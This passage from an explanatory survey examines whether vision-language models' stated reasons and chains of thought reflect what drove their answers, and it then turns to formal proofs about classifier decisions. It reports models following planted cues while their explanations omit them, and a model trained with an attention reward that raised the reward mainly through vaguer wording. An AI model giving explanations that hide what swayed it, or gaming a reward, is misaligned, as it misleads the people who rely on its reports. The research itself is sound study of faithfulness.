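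With four models, there were 2,080 runs. Average accuracy fell at every step, from 93.8% for the bare label to 90.1% for the axioms. The results for each model look rather different:

| Format | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | LLaMA 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% |
| English explanation | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% |
| Features | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% |
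| IF–THEN rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% |
| Axioms | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% |

Most of the fall comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, which lost 12.1 percentage points. The average for the other three models fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 95% in every format, and LLaMA 4 Scout did slightly better with axioms than with the label alone. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that formal notation hurt one small model badly and had little effect on the others.

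The explanations worsened more than the labels did. A separate language model graded them from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, and on most qualities its grades agreed reasonably well with those of three researchers. For logical coherence, the three less formal formats scored between 4.7 and 4.9, but the axioms scored 2.97. The axioms also left out much of what the pictures showed, although they contained few false claims. The models had apparently learned what description logic looks like but could not use it to say much about a picture. Oddly, the format closest to a derivation produced the worst reasoning. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suspect that developers have not trained models to write it.

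One of the nine grades measured whether an explanation names features that separate the chosen class from the alternatives. This grade was related to accuracy in every format, with a correlation between 0.30 and 0.35 in the three less formal ones. The correlation is modest, but it means the reasons were somewhat weaker when the label was wrong, as useful reasons should be. In early trials, the researchers saw models name a flower's species correctly while miscounting its petals. None of the nine grades measures whether the reasons affected the choice of label.

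### Are the steps true of the picture?

A chain of thought about a picture mixes perception steps, such as "the object has a back", with reasoning steps, such as "so it is not a stool". Uppaal and colleagues check the perception steps against the picture using another vision-language model, Claude 4 Sonnet. It first writes a detailed description of the picture, then sorts the steps into the two kinds and marks whether the picture supports each perception step. On 300 samples, its ratings correlated with those of two human annotators at 0.93 for sorting the steps and 0.69 for judging whether they were supported. The property they measure, which they call "visual faithfulness", is whether a step is true of the picture, and a true step may still have had no effect on the answer.

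ThinkLite-VL, a model with about 7 billion coefficients, correctly answered 35.0% of a set of questions about visual details, even though only 8.4% of its perception steps were false. A reader who found the steps true would have learned little about whether to believe the answer.

Uppaal and colleagues also try to repair false steps. When a detector flags one, ThinkLite-VL has a limited number of attempts to rewrite it, then continues from the corrected version. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, the rate of false steps fell to 1.7% and accuracy rose to 39.7%. With ThinkLite-VL checking its own steps, the rate fell only to 6.5% and accuracy dropped slightly, to 33.3%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the stronger model's ability to read the picture.

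*WISE* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write truer steps in the first place. For each training picture, decision trees pick out a few concepts that distinguish its class from the others. Concepts present in the picture come first ("it has a red eye"), then, if needed, absent ones that rule out the remaining classes. A template turns the concepts into sentences, and the model learns from the pictures, sentences and labels together.

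Across eight image datasets, 88% of the concepts that the trained model stated agreed with human annotations, compared with 51% when researchers only prompted the same model to reason step by step. The chains of reasoning are also short. For birds, the model mentioned about seven of 312 possible attributes, and only 65% of those it mentioned were correct.

The model labelled 82.7% of pictures correctly after training with chains, barely more than the 82.0% after training on labels alone, so it evidently didn't need the written concepts to recognise most classes. Jiang and colleagues also make the training chains by working backwards from the correct label, which is a problem because a model could learn from them to recognise the species first and then list its usual features. Concept bottleneck models seem to do this when they report a blue crown on a blue jay whose crown is yellow, and comparing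 their output with annotations on ordinary photographs would not reveal it.

### Does the answer depend on the steps?

Researchers can test whether a reasoning step affected a model's answer by changing the step and seeing what happens to the answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that can zoom in on parts of a picture while they reason, so their chains of thought alternate between text and enlarged crops. The researchers either asked GPT-4o to insert mistakes into the text or replaced each crop with one from the wrong part of the picture, then compared accuracy with and without the change.

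On a test of finding small objects in large photographs, mistakes in the text lowered accuracy by 13.1 percentage points for DeepEyes and 8.2 for Pixel-Reasoner. Wrong crops lowered it by only 1.1 and 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their own chains of reasoning.

The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the researchers kept the text fixed when they replaced the crops. Suppose a model zooms in on a flag and writes "the flag is red". If someone then replaces the crop with a patch of sky, the model can still use that sentence and the original photograph. The crop may have mattered a great deal when the model wrote the sentence. A more damaging result comes from a separate check, in which GPT-4o received only the crops and could answer the question correctly in 59% of DeepEyes's cases and 41% of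 Pixel-Reasoner's. Although the zooming looked like a search for evidence, the crops often didn't contain enough of it to answer the question.

Another approach is to add something that could sway the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, showed models pictures of coloured polygons and asked multiple-choice questions about their colours. They suggested a wrong option through marks in the picture, a written hint, or both, and left the polygon itself unchanged. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly called an eight-sided polygon purple without these cues. With either cue, it answered "red" and gave reasons that did not mention the cue.

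The main comparison used 50 scenes that this model had answered correctly without cues. With marks alone, it chose the endorsed wrong answer in 44 scenes, and in 40 of these its explanation did not mention the marks. With marks and a written hint, it chose the wrong answer in 49 scenes, and its explanation mentioned neither cue in only six of these. Adding the hint therefore raised the error rate from 88% to 98%, but a researcher who counted only unmentioned influences would think it had made the model much better, because these fell from 80% of scenes to 12%.

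Even the explanations that mentioned a cue were usually incomplete. Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 came with explanations that mentioned only the written hint, three only the marks, and five both. Asking the model to give its visual evidence and mention any cues didn't make it less likely to follow them. On 40 of the scenes, this request left no influence unmentioned, but the model still chose the endorsed answer in 39. On photographs in which the researchers had recoloured objects, errors rose from 83.1% to 95.4%.

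These results vary between models and tasks. In small tests of newer commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity, and its explanations never mentioned them. It did not follow them on any of 48 recoloured photographs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them in 20 of 42 polygon scenes and mentioned a cue every time. An explanation that doesn't mention cues is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the same model behaves on the same kind of question.

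Rahimiakbar and colleagues also looked at how written reasons affect an answer. They took 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and gave Qwen2.5-VL different texts to continue from:

| Text before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The model's chain of thought for the picture with cues | 3 |
| Its chain of thought for the picture without cues | 30 |
| Only the answer from the picture without cues | 38 |
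| The chain for the picture without cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

The bare answer worked better than the full chain of thought. The model adopted the bare answer all 50 times, including the 12 times it was wrong. Without the answer, the chain was nearly useless, so its large effect came mainly from the few words that named the answer. The rest was mostly general advice about how to approach the question, and specific observations might have helped more.

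Readers usually see only the finished text, which makes an unfaithful chain hard to spot. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts study more than 1,000 chains of thought that four language models wrote for questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. Of the 790 that ended in a correct answer, the experts judged 185 to be unfaithful, for example because the steps seemed to rationalise an answer the model had already chosen. This figure is uncertain because the experts couldn't observe the models' computations and relied on signs such as skipped steps, which also occur in sound textbook proofs.

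Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, look for evidence of faithfulness inside the network instead. Their method translates the activity at each layer into words it makes the model likely to produce, then learns how these words develop differently in faithful and unfaithful chains. Across five collections of chains, it reached a balanced accuracy of about 75% for one text-only model and 74% for another, where guessing would give 50%. For the first of these models, a language model that only read the chains averaged 57.5%. The network's activity therefore contains useful evidence, but a detector that is wrong about a quarter of the time can't establish that a particular chain is faithful. Four of the five collections come from FaithCoT-Bench, so the detector is also affected by the uncertainty in the experts' judgements.

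### Training the words to fit the attention

Some developers try to make a model's reasons match the parts of the picture it uses. Berger and colleagues reward a model for directing its attention to the things it is writing about. For each step that describes the picture, a second model finds the region described. The reward is the average attention on that region divided by the highest attention on any patch.

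Suppose a picture of a chair has four patches, and the model's attention is 0.1 on the seat, 0.3 on the back, 0.2 on the floor and 0.4 on a corner of the wall. If the model writes about the seat, the reward is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. It can increase the reward by shifting its attention to the seat, or by writing about the back instead, which gives 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 without any change in attention.

Training mostly changed the wording of the model's reasoning, which became about a third shorter and referred to larger regions. Berger and colleagues gave the old and new versions of the model identical text to see whether attention had changed too. In the two parts of the network that the reward measured, attention was no more focused on the regions in the text than before, though it was slightly more focused when averaged over the whole layer. The model's mean score on 25 tests was 64.3, compared with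 63.5 after the same training without the attention reward.

Changing the words may be the right way to make a report more faithful, because a report should fit what it describes. But a model can also improve the match by using vaguer words, since "the furniture" covers more of the picture than "the armrest". Attention is also an imperfect guide to what matters. Berger and colleagues examined four vision-language models and found that all of them gave too much attention to the borders of pictures. In one model, the top left patch received more than six times its equal share, though few readers would accept that corner as a reason for calling something a chair. People who marked the regions needed to answer the same questions mostly chose areas near the centre.

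Liu and colleagues change the reward for zooming in. They attribute the useless crops to earlier training that rewarded models for including crops, regardless of what the crops showed. Their version rewards crops only if another model can answer the question from them alone, and it gives a larger reward for smaller crops. Without the preference for small crops, their model learned to select huge regions, even the entire picture.

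With the full reward, the crops were sufficient for the right answer in 76% of cases, up from 41% for Pixel-Reasoner. Replacing the crops with wrong ones now lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, a small effect but no longer easily explained by chance. Mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8 points. Readers of these chains are much more likely to find real evidence in the crops, although the answer still depends mainly on the text.

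### What people say about their own judgements

People also give reasons that omit the real cause. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, no shoppers mentioned the stockings' position. When the experimenters suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

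In another experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their judgements, so they report a plausible cause and are right when it happens to be the real one.

Ben Newell and David Shanks dispute the stockings result in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014). If shoppers inspected the pairs from left to right and tended to favour the latest one, position affected their choice only by setting the order of inspection. So a shopper who denied choosing a pair because it was on the right may have been telling the truth.

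An experiment with photographs is harder to explain away. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

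Describing a face in words can also make it harder to recognise. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler tested this in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (1990) by showing people a video of a bank robbery. Some viewers then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated task. Those who wrote a description were 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a set of photographs.

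In 2014, dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment together. When people described the robber right after the video, they were only 4 percentage points less likely to identify him. When they waited 20 minutes before describing him, the difference was 16 points. The effect seems real, but it is smaller than in the original study and depends heavily on timing.

Models can have similar trouble. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2025), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues gave them six tasks that people do worse at when they deliberate. Writing a chain of thought clearly made the models worse at three of the tasks. In one of the three, the task was to recognise a face among others that fit the same description, and all six vision-language models tested did worse when they reasoned in words first. A description such as "a young man with short brown hair" can't help, because it is true of every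 face in the set.

Another of the three tasks was to learn labels for vehicles when a simple rule fitted most but not all of them. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it needed more than four times as many passes through the examples, apparently because it kept returning to the general rule. In the remaining three tasks, a chain of thought sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The models are old, but the reason for the failures may well apply to newer ones. A chain of thought is likely to hurt when the distinction that matters is hard to put into words, as it often is with faces.

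### Hinton's objection

Geoffrey Hinton has argued against requiring neural networks to provide reasons for their decisions, because people can't explain how they do most things either. In a 2018 interview with *Wired*, he said it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on explanations. Someone who has to explain a hiring decision, he argued, will make up a story. He said that a network that recognises pedestrians has learned perhaps a billion numbers, and that if there were simple rules for the task, programmers would have solved it long ago. He would regulate such systems by testing how well they perform.

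The experiments on people support much of this. Nobody can explain how their visual system finds a chair in a photograph, and it would be unreasonable to reject a classifier only because it can't explain how it does this either.

But people can give evidence for the claim. Someone who says "that's a chair" can point to the seat and the back for others to see. If doubt remains, someone can sit on the chair. None of this requires knowing how the first person recognised it. Sarkar makes the related point that everyday explanations between people rarely mention psychological or neurological mechanisms but usually serve their purpose. By this standard, a vision-language model's reasons can be useful even if they are unfaithful. "It has an upright back" is evidence for "chair" if the photograph shows an upright back, whatever caused the model to write the sentence. The false reports about polygons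 would fail the same check, because anyone can see that the polygon is purple.

This kind of evidence can exist even for skills that seem impossible to explain. Professional chick sexers learn to tell male from female chicks through long practice and find it hard to say how they do it. With an expert's help, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar identified the shape to look for and described it in brief instructions. Their paper *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987) reports that these instructions raised novices' accuracy on a set of photographs from 60.5% to 84%, about the same as the experts'. The novices could check the shape and usually get the right answer, whether or not the experts themselves had been using this rule.

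The reply has limits because reasons about photographs rarely amount to a proof. Lean can check a complete proof however a model found it, but no such program can check that a seat and a back make something a chair. A sofa also has a seat and a back, so a model that wrongly labels one "chair" can support the label with true statements, as can a person. The reader also needs to know what counts against the label, and a model that writes its reasons to fit its answer may leave that out.

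Checking the evidence for one photograph also doesn't answer Hinton's objection for the next one. We have long experience of the mistakes people make. A friend who can't explain how she recognises chairs is still very unlikely to call an empty corner of a dining room a chair because the room has a table. A network might make that mistake even after giving true and sensible reasons for a hundred earlier photographs.

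## Proving facts about a classifier's decision

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about its output. A proof can cover infinitely many pictures at once, while testing shows only what the classifier does with the pictures in the test.

The four-pixel network, for example, computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), and returns "chair" if the score, 2h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, is positive. This is a proof that it returns "chair" for every picture with a white top row:

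1. Both top pixels are 1, so h₁ = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.
2. h₂ is the larger of 0 and another number, so it is at least 0.
3. The score is therefore at least 2 × 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is positive.

These lines are a derivation. The network's trace covered one picture, but this proof holds for any bottom row.

### Pixels that are enough for the label

Theorems of this kind can explain a decision by identifying pixels that were enough to produce it. For a given picture, a set of pixels is sufficient if every allowed picture that matches the original on those pixels gets the same label. The full set of pixels is always sufficient, so researchers look for minimal sets, which stop being sufficient if they lose any one pixel. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives several names for a minimal set, including abductive explanation, prime implicant and sufficient reason.

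For the picture (1, 1, 0.9, 0.2), with each pixel allowed to range from 0 to 1, the proof above shows that pixels 1 and 2 are sufficient. Pixels 3 and 4 are also sufficient. They make h₂ equal to 0.7, and h₁ is at least 0, so the score is at least 0.2. Both sets are minimal. If only pixel 1 keeps its value, for instance, the picture could become (1, 0, 0, 0), which scores −0.5. The decision therefore has two correct explanations with no pixels in common.

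Minimal sets for the same decision can also differ in size. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three inputs, where the first is sufficient alone and the other two are sufficient together.

Knowing only one of the sets can be misleading. The top row is enough to guarantee the label, but turning it black would not change the label, because the bottom row would keep the score at 0.2. Changing the label requires altering at least one pixel in each row, so the smallest changes involve pixels 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4. Each minimal sufficient set contains a pixel from each of these pairs, and removing any pixel from the set would leave some pair with none. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* describes this as a general relationship, so a complete list of the minimal sufficient sets determines the complete list of smallest changes, and vice versa.

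The answer also depends on which pictures are allowed. If every pixel can take any value, most of the allowed pictures are meaningless noise, so researchers usually let each pixel change by only a small amount. In the example, if no pixel can change by more than 0.3, the score can't fall below 0.4, so the label can't change even if no pixel is held fixed. With a limit of 0.4, the score can fall to −0.1, but holding any one of the four pixels fixed prevents this.

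### How a solver finds the pixels

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) finds such sets by starting with every pixel fixed and trying to release pixels one at a time. For each pixel, a solver checks whether any allowed change to it, combined with any allowed changes to the pixels already released, could alter the label. If not, VeriX releases the pixel. Otherwise the pixel stays in the explanation, and the solver supplies an altered picture with a different label as evidence.

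For the four-pixel network, trying the top row first releases pixels 1 and 2 and leaves 3 and 4 as the explanation. Trying the bottom row first leaves pixels 1 and 2 instead. VeriX chooses an order by measuring how much the network's confidence changes when it alters each pixel, and tries the least influential pixels first. For handwritten digits, its explanations averaged 181 pixels, compared with 294 for random orders.

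The solver has to cover infinitely many pictures, and a quick way to do this is to compute a range for each unit. With pixels 1 and 2 fixed, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so the score is between 1.5 and 2.5. But this method ignores how the units' values depend on each other. If one unit computes x and another computes 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, their sum is always 1, but adding their ranges gives 0 to 2.

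When the ranges are too loose, the solver can consider a separate case for each combination of units that could be switched on. In each case the network is a weighted sum, which is easy to handle, but n units can give up to 2ⁿ cases. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that the problem is NP-complete, and the known exact methods for such problems can take exponential time. Their method saves time by merging units that behave alike. The merged network returns ranges wide enough to include the original network's outputs, so any set that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original.

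Solvers usually have a time limit. If VeriX's solver runs out of time on a pixel, the pixel stays in the explanation. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

### Results on real networks

VeriX took about three minutes per picture on a small network for handwritten digits, when each pixel could change by up to 5% of the full brightness range. For traffic signs, it took 14 minutes and returned an average of 357 pixels, even though each pixel could change by only 0.5%.

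The explanation for a handwritten "2" includes parts of the black background as well as the white strokes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the background matters because white pixels on the left or in the middle could have turned the digit into a "0" or a "3".

They also tested Anchors, an older method that uses samples to find parts of a picture that seem sufficient for its label. They placed each explanation on top of 1,000 other pictures from the same collection. Only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs kept the same label every time. This shows the weakness of sampling, but the comparison with VeriX isn't quite fair. VeriX's guarantee covers only small changes in brightness, so its explanations might fail the same test.

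Larger networks take much longer. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report these averages for CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 1,024 pixels each:

| ReLU units | Coefficients | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in the set | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 157,000 | 2/255 | 204 | 14 seconds |
| 24,600 | 218,000 | 8/255 | 462 | 19 minutes |
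| 230,000 | 17.2 million | 16/255 | 733 | 109 minutes |

The last row covers only three photographs, and the network's developers had trained it to be easy to verify. The sets in that row are sufficient but may not be minimal. Of the 733 pixels, the solver could not decide about 266. It found that changing any one of the other 467 could alter the label if the undecided and released pixels changed too. De Palma and colleagues also used the standard definition, which keeps undecided pixels fixed. That search took seven hours per photograph and found no label-altering change for any pixel.

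Boumazouza and colleagues produced explanations for a small network related to ResNet-50, also on CIFAR-10, in about 32 minutes each, while exact methods ran out of time or memory on the same network. On average, their method could release fewer than half of the pixels, even though each pixel was allowed to change by only 2/255.

These networks are all much smaller than ResNet-50, which takes pictures with 49 times as many pixels. Faster solvers may be able to handle a network that large, but the sets of pixels would also have to get smaller, because knowing that 72% of a photograph's pixels are enough for its label doesn't explain much about why it got that label.

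### Formulas and concepts instead of pixels

A sufficient condition can also be a formula that relates pixels to one another. The four-pixel network returns "chair" whenever x₁ + x₂ > 1.25. This condition covers many more pictures than fixing both pixels at 1, and shows that a higher value of one pixel can make up for a lower value of the other. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) use solvers to find formulas that can express such relationships. Their main experiments used image networks with up to 14 layers of 50 units, whereas an earlier version of the approach always ran out of time by the fourth layer. The formulas are still large and complex, so people need further tools to interpret them.

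Another option is to prove facts about named concepts. The classifier that told chairs from stools used the score 3 × seat + 2 × back + 1 × legs − 4.5. If all three concepts score 1, seat and back are sufficient, because the total stays positive (5 − 4.5 = 0.5) even if the score for legs drops to 0. No other pair is enough. The explanation "it has a seat and a back, so it is a chair whatever its legs are like" is short, readable and proven for this classifier.

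*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) does something similar for ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a photograph with stored parts of training pictures. It argues that explanations made of sufficient sets of pixels are correct but hard to interpret, and uses sets of stored parts instead. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) look for minimal sufficient sets of concepts in deep vision models and display them as heatmaps.

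These explanations are much closer to what a person would call a reason. But the proof in the chair example starts from the concept scores, and it can't show that those scores describe the picture correctly.

People often want to know why a picture got one label rather than a particular alternative. Robinette, Oguz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, let the user choose the alternative, such as "stool" for a picture of a chair, then prove that certain changes to the picture can't make the classifier give that label. They tested the method on small pictures of characters and traffic signs, and on a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway.

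### Understanding a network shortens the proof

Proofs can also cover a network's overall performance. Suppose each pixel of a four-pixel picture has 256 possible levels of brightness, and someone wants to prove that the network labels at least a certain share of all such pictures "chair". Without looking inside the network, they would have to run it on all 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) pictures, which would give the exact share, about 41%.

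Someone who knows how the first unit works can use the fact that x₁ + x₂ > 1.25 is enough for the label "chair". They then only have to check the 65,536 possible top rows to prove that at least 28% of pictures get that label. This proof is much shorter, but its bound is lower because it ignores pictures that need the bottom row to get the label.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied this trade-off in small transformers. Each network received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest. The 151 trained networks were 99.92% accurate on average.

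They first worked out how the networks did the task. Attention went mostly to the larger numbers, increasing about 3.4 times whenever a number went up by one. The network then copied the number that received the most attention. The researchers used different amounts of this knowledge to prove lower bounds on accuracy:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy proven | Unexplained dimensions |
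|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the inside | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| How the network divides into parts | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| How those parts work | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The first proof runs the network on every possible input. The second shows that checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough. The third also uses the network's attention pattern, which depends almost entirely on the size of the number receiving attention. This lets the proof sort many smaller numbers into groups and assume the worst case for each group.

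The last column shows how many numbers are still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely if all the proof's assumptions about its structure are right. Without any knowledge of the network's internals, a complete description would need a table of 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or about 1.1 billion entries.

This suggests a way to measure how much people understand about a network. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high accuracy with little computation. Both requirements are necessary, because running every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding, and proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. The test is strict because the proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Among some proofs that simplified the attention in the same way, the bound tended to be higher for networks that the simplification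 described more accurately.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge explanations of how a network works, regardless of how researchers found those explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues the related goal of automatically discovering circuits with provable guarantees.

The measure may be too strict for larger networks. Suppose an explanation leaves out a hundred small terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are random, they usually add up to something around 0.1 in size, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for a total of 1. Such errors can grow from one part of a network to the next. In one case, Gross and colleagues had to allow for a worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation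 of why these errors stay small in practice. If so, a weak bound could mean that people have missed something important, or only that they can't prove the omitted terms are harmless.

### No definition to prove the label against

The proofs about individual pictures are as strict as derivations in algebra. One small qualification is that Kolárik and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, although computers round their results, because proofs about rounded arithmetic are much harder. Even a perfect proof shows only that the output follows from the classifier's computation, not that the label is correct. VeriX, for example, explains correct and incorrect labels in the same way.

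Proofs about the output can still provide some evidence about the claim. If no change of up to 2/255 per pixel can alter a picture's label, then nobody can have produced that label by making such a change to a picture the network labels differently. This rules out one cause of error, faint added patterns of that size, which can change a label from "panda" to "gibbon". A proof can also be a reason to doubt a label. If a copyright tag in the corner is enough for the label "horse", whatever the rest of the picture shows, the classifier is not recognising horses.

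Proving that the label is right requires a formal specification, an exact statement of which pictures should get which labels. Gross and colleagues' method works for any performance measure that has a formal specification. Their own task has an obvious one, because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition. Nobody has specified exactly which arrays of pixels show a chair, and the word "chair" probably has no exact definition even for solid objects.

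A collection of labelled photographs can stand in for a specification. Running a classifier on the whole collection can then prove that it classifies 84% of the photographs correctly, but this is an ordinary accuracy test. The proof doesn't cover photographs outside the collection, and it assumes that people wrote the correct labels.

A proof could also start from a functional definition of a chair. Stark and Bowyer's program gives an exact rule for which three-dimensional shapes are chairs, and graphics software can turn those shapes into pictures. Someone could then try to prove that a classifier returns "chair" for every picture of a shape that passes the rule, within some range of viewpoints and lighting. This would be a theorem about chairs as the program defines them, and because that definition includes an upside-down trash can, the classifier would have to return "chair" for one.
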